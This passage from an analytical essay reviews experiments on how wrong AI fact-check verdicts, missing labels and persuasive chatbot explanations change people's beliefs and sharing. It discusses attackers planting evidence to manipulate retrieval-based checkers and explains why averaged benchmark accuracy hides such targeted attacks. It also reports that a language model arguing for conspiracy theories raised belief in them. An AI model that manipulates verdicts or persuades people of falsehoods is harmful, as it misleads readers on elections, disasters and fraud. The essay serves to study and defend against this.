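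The warnings in those experiments were correct and came from professionals, so the results show how much an attacker gains by removing a warning. If 40 of 100 readers would believe a false post without a label, a 27.6% reduction leaves about 29. Removing the label would therefore lead about 11 more readers to believe the post, but the experiments don't show how many more would believe it if the label said "true".

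Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested that case directly in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. Their analysis of news headlines covers 11,780 observations from 589 participants. Participants rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI system's sometimes incorrect label, and could then revise their rating. A wrong "true" label raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points. When the system also explained why the headline was supposedly true, belief rose by a further 0.32 points.

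People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were no better protected, while those who trusted AI more were more affected by wrong labels. Explanations whose conclusions didn't follow from their premises were less convincing. The explanations came from GPT-3, an old model, but the researchers had chosen the best of several for each headline. Participants revised their ratings straight after seeing the label and had no source to open, so the effect may be smaller for readers who look elsewhere before deciding.

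DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, often cited for the same point, didn't include a false headline labelled true. They showed 2,159 Americans 20 true and 20 false political headlines, and gave some participants assessments by ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT correctly rejected 18 of the false headlines and was unsure about the other two. Overall, seeing its assessments didn't significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. Human fact-checks improved it by 18 percentage points.

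In a more recent survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, *@Grok Is This True?* found that AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Earlier evidence on AI fact-checks was less favorable, likely in part because ChatGPT 3.5 was unsure about 13 of the 20 true headlines. If people now respond to AI verdicts as strongly as to professional ones, manipulated verdicts probably do more harm, even though correct ones also do more good.

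### Explanations, persuasion and sharing

A written justification can make errors harder to notice. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared people who received an AI explanation with people who had only the source document. Those who received the explanation trusted the AI more and were worse at detecting its errors. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*, Si, Goyal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from experiments with 80 crowdworkers.

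*Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. People relied on wrong advice no more when it came with an explanation than when it didn't. The explanations quoted relevant parts of the evidence and said how they bore on the verdict, and the paper suggests that readers may notice when the evidence doesn't fit the verdict. Planted evidence would remove that clue, because the quoted passages would support the wrong verdict.

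*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion instead of verdicts. In four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a language model instructed to argue for or against it. In the first study, which used a version of GPT-4o with almost no safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version of GPT-4o had similar effects.

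These changes are large, but a conversation tailored to one person's doubts is much more persuasive than a label under a post. The results probably apply most to chatbots that let people ask follow-up questions about a verdict.

An instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories even without that instruction, and people who talked to it believed them less afterwards. Neither safeguard would necessarily help a manipulated fact-checker. A model that has retrieved planted evidence may follow an instruction to be truthful and still give the attacker's verdict, because nothing else it found shows that the evidence is false.

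The same research provides the best objection to the third premise, because people's willingness to share changed much less than their beliefs. The fourth study asked participants to write a social-media post about their theory and say how likely they were to publish it. Conversations against the theories reduced the proportion of people willing to publish a supportive post by 23.9 percentage points. Conversations in favour raised it by less than 9 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4, and neither increase was statistically significant.

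Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about what they publish because sharing falsehoods can damage their reputation. If so, a "supported" verdict might help an attacker by giving people an excuse to share. There is some evidence that positive labels encourage sharing. DeVerna and colleagues found that willingness to share a true headline rose by 11 points when ChatGPT correctly judged it to be true. None of these experiments tested whether a "true" label has the same effect on a false headline.

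### How a missing label can help a falsehood

An attacker may not need a "supported" verdict, because when a platform puts warnings on some false stories, readers may assume that a story without one has passed a check. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) named this effect and showed that it can follow from reasonable inference.

A simplified version of their model assumes that fact-checkers never make mistakes. Let $p$ be the probability that a headline is true before the reader looks for a label, and let $c$ be the share of headlines that the fact-checkers have examined. Only false headlines receive labels, so every true headline stays unlabelled, along with the false ones that nobody has checked. The probability that an unlabelled headline is true is

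$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{no label}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-c)}$$

If $p$ is 40% and the fact-checkers examine half of all headlines, the result is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), or 57%. A false headline that escapes the check therefore looks more credible than it would on a platform with no fact-checking. At 5% coverage the probability rises only to 41%, but at 90% it reaches 87%, so an attacker gains more from a missing label when the checker covers more headlines.

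Pennycook and colleagues tested the effect in two studies. In the first, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of headlines, and the researchers marked half of the false ones "disputed" for one group. That group gave the unmarked false headlines an average score of 0.229 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.220 in the group that saw no warnings. The difference is tiny, but it is a third as large as the effect of the warnings. About a fifth of the people asked thought unmarked headlines had passed a check.

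The second study used a conspicuous "FALSE" stamp and asked 1,568 people what they would consider sharing.

| False headlines | Would consider sharing (%) |
|---|---|
| Stamped "FALSE" | 16.1 |
| No stamp, in the group that saw no stamps at all | 29.8 |
| No stamp, in the group that saw stamps on other headlines | 36.2 |

An attacker who keeps the warning stamp off one headline while the others still carry it raises sharing of that headline from 16.1% to 36.2%. Of those 20 percentage points, about 14 come from losing the warning and 6 from the implied truth effect. The implied truth effect is probably smaller in everyday use, because the researchers had told participants that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines.

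A "not enough evidence" verdict gives readers more information than no label, because it tells them that the checker looked and couldn't decide. How they should respond depends on which claims usually get that verdict. In the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, ChatGPT was unsure about 13 true headlines and 2 false ones, so a headline it was unsure about had a 13 in 15 chance of being true. For the two false headlines, its uncertainty raised belief by 9.1 points and willingness to share by 9.8. Two headlines are weak evidence, but these figures suggest that forcing an undecided verdict on a falsehood can make people more likely to believe it and more willing to share it, as well as removing a warning.

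Labelling true headlines as well removes the ambiguity, because a missing label then means only that nobody has checked. When Pennycook and colleagues added "TRUE" stamps, the implied truth effect disappeared and even reversed slightly. But people also became somewhat more willing to share headlines with the stamp, which would give an attacker more reason to aim for a "supported" verdict.

### True reports discredited and trust lost

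An attacker can also use a checker to discredit an accurate report. ChatGPT wrongly called four of the 20 true headlines false, and belief in them fell by 12.75 percentage points. Danry and colleagues report a bigger effect on true headlines than on false ones. A wrong "false" label lowered belief in true headlines by 1.72 points on their five-point scale, and an explanation lowered it by another 0.72. The evidence that wrong verdicts discredit true reports is therefore at least as good as the evidence that they promote false ones.

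Readers may have little other information to judge by when this happens. *Fact-check?* found that Community Notes contributors wrote 2,981 notes confirming the accuracy of posts that users had asked Grok about, but X's rules kept all of them off the posts. The study also cites a review of 67 experimental articles, which found that people are worse at recognising true news than false news. A wrong "false" verdict may therefore reinforce doubts that many readers already have.

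The effect on trust may depend on whether people discover the error. In the first study by Costello and colleagues, participants trusted generative AI more after the model had argued for a conspiracy theory, before they learned that it had misled them. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) tested an automatic checker that gave the right label in only 12 of 29 cases involving misleading claims, and one participant stopped using it after noticing a single wrong verdict. That is only one person, but journalists or election officials might reasonably do the same.

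When people lose trust in a manipulated checker, its next wrong verdict does less harm, but they may also ignore its correct ones. Martel and Rand's results suggest that correct verdicts would lose much of their effect but not all of it, since warnings still worked on people who distrusted fact-checkers, with less than half the average effect on belief. The loss may also differ by party, because Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok's fact-checks when they knew that Grok had written them. A scandal could therefore lead one party's supporters to abandon a checker while the other's kept using it.

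### Whether corrections arrive in time

Corrections can work very well if people see them. After conversations in which a model argued for conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues told participants that the model had misled them, then used a second model to rebut its false claims. In the first study, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. This is strong evidence that a false verdict does not do permanent damage.

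However, every participant received the correction immediately, and it addressed the claims they had just read. Someone who reads a wrong verdict on a phone may never return to it. If only one reader in ten saw an equally effective correction, average belief would fall by 1.9 points and would still be 11.7 points above where it started.

On X, a second opinion often comes late or not at all. *Fact-check?* reports that 84.4% of the posts in its final sample had no Community Note of any kind. Where contributors did write one, the median note came half an hour after someone had asked Grok. A fact-checker's operator could send a correction to everyone who had asked about the claim, but would first have to learn that the verdict was wrong.

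The effect of a correction may also fade. *Assessing How Fact-Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* notes that earlier research often found this happening within days or weeks. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* describes the continued influence effect, in which information keeps affecting people's judgements after they learn it is suspect. The influence of a false verdict might fade too, but the studies by Danry and colleagues and by DeVerna and colleagues measured belief only immediately after people saw the verdict. Even a few hours of influence would be enough to do harm if the verdict supported a false report that polling stations had closed.

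### Why average accuracy hides the danger

Suppose a checker judges 10,000 claims and an attacker targets 50 of them with a 42% success rate, changing about 21 verdicts. Even if all 21 would otherwise have been correct, overall accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points, too little to notice in an ordinary benchmark. But the attacker chose those claims for their effect, while the checker's other mistakes fall on all sorts of claims, many of which hardly anyone reads.

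Accuracy weighted by readers would show the difference. If claim $i$ has $n_i$ readers, and $c_i$ is 1 when its verdict is correct and 0 when it is wrong, the weighted accuracy is

$$\frac{\sum_i n_i c_i}{\sum_i n_i}$$

Suppose an attack changes 21 of a fact-checker's 10,000 verdicts from right to wrong. Each of those 21 has 50,000 readers, each of the others has 100, and the checker is right on 75% of the others. Weighted by readers, the checker's accuracy falls from 88% to 37%, although its ordinary accuracy score, which counts every verdict equally, barely changes.

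That example assumes a very successful attacker. If the manipulated verdicts had 500 readers each, they would account for only about 1% of all readings. Widely read verdicts also get more scrutiny, so somebody is more likely to notice the error. The danger therefore depends at least as much on audience size as on the attack success rate.

This makes the fifth premise the hardest to defend. For a single attacked claim, a wrong verdict that people believe is worse than no verdict. But a checker also gives correct verdicts, and the 1,592-person experiment suggests that AI fact-checks generally improve what people believe. The checker would be worse than nothing only if manipulated verdicts reached a large share of its readers, or did far more harm per reader than a correct verdict does good. A manipulated verdict about a fake disaster charity could meet the second condition, because some readers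 would lose money.

Without the checker, people would probably turn to a search engine, where they could find the same planted pages. In NPR's test, chatbots debunked propaganda more often than ordinary search engines did. A more useful comparison is between a checker that always gives a verdict and one that refuses to judge the claims most open to manipulation, such as breaking news with only a few unknown sources. Even that choice is difficult, because some readers would take a refusal as a sign that the story was true (the implied truth effect).
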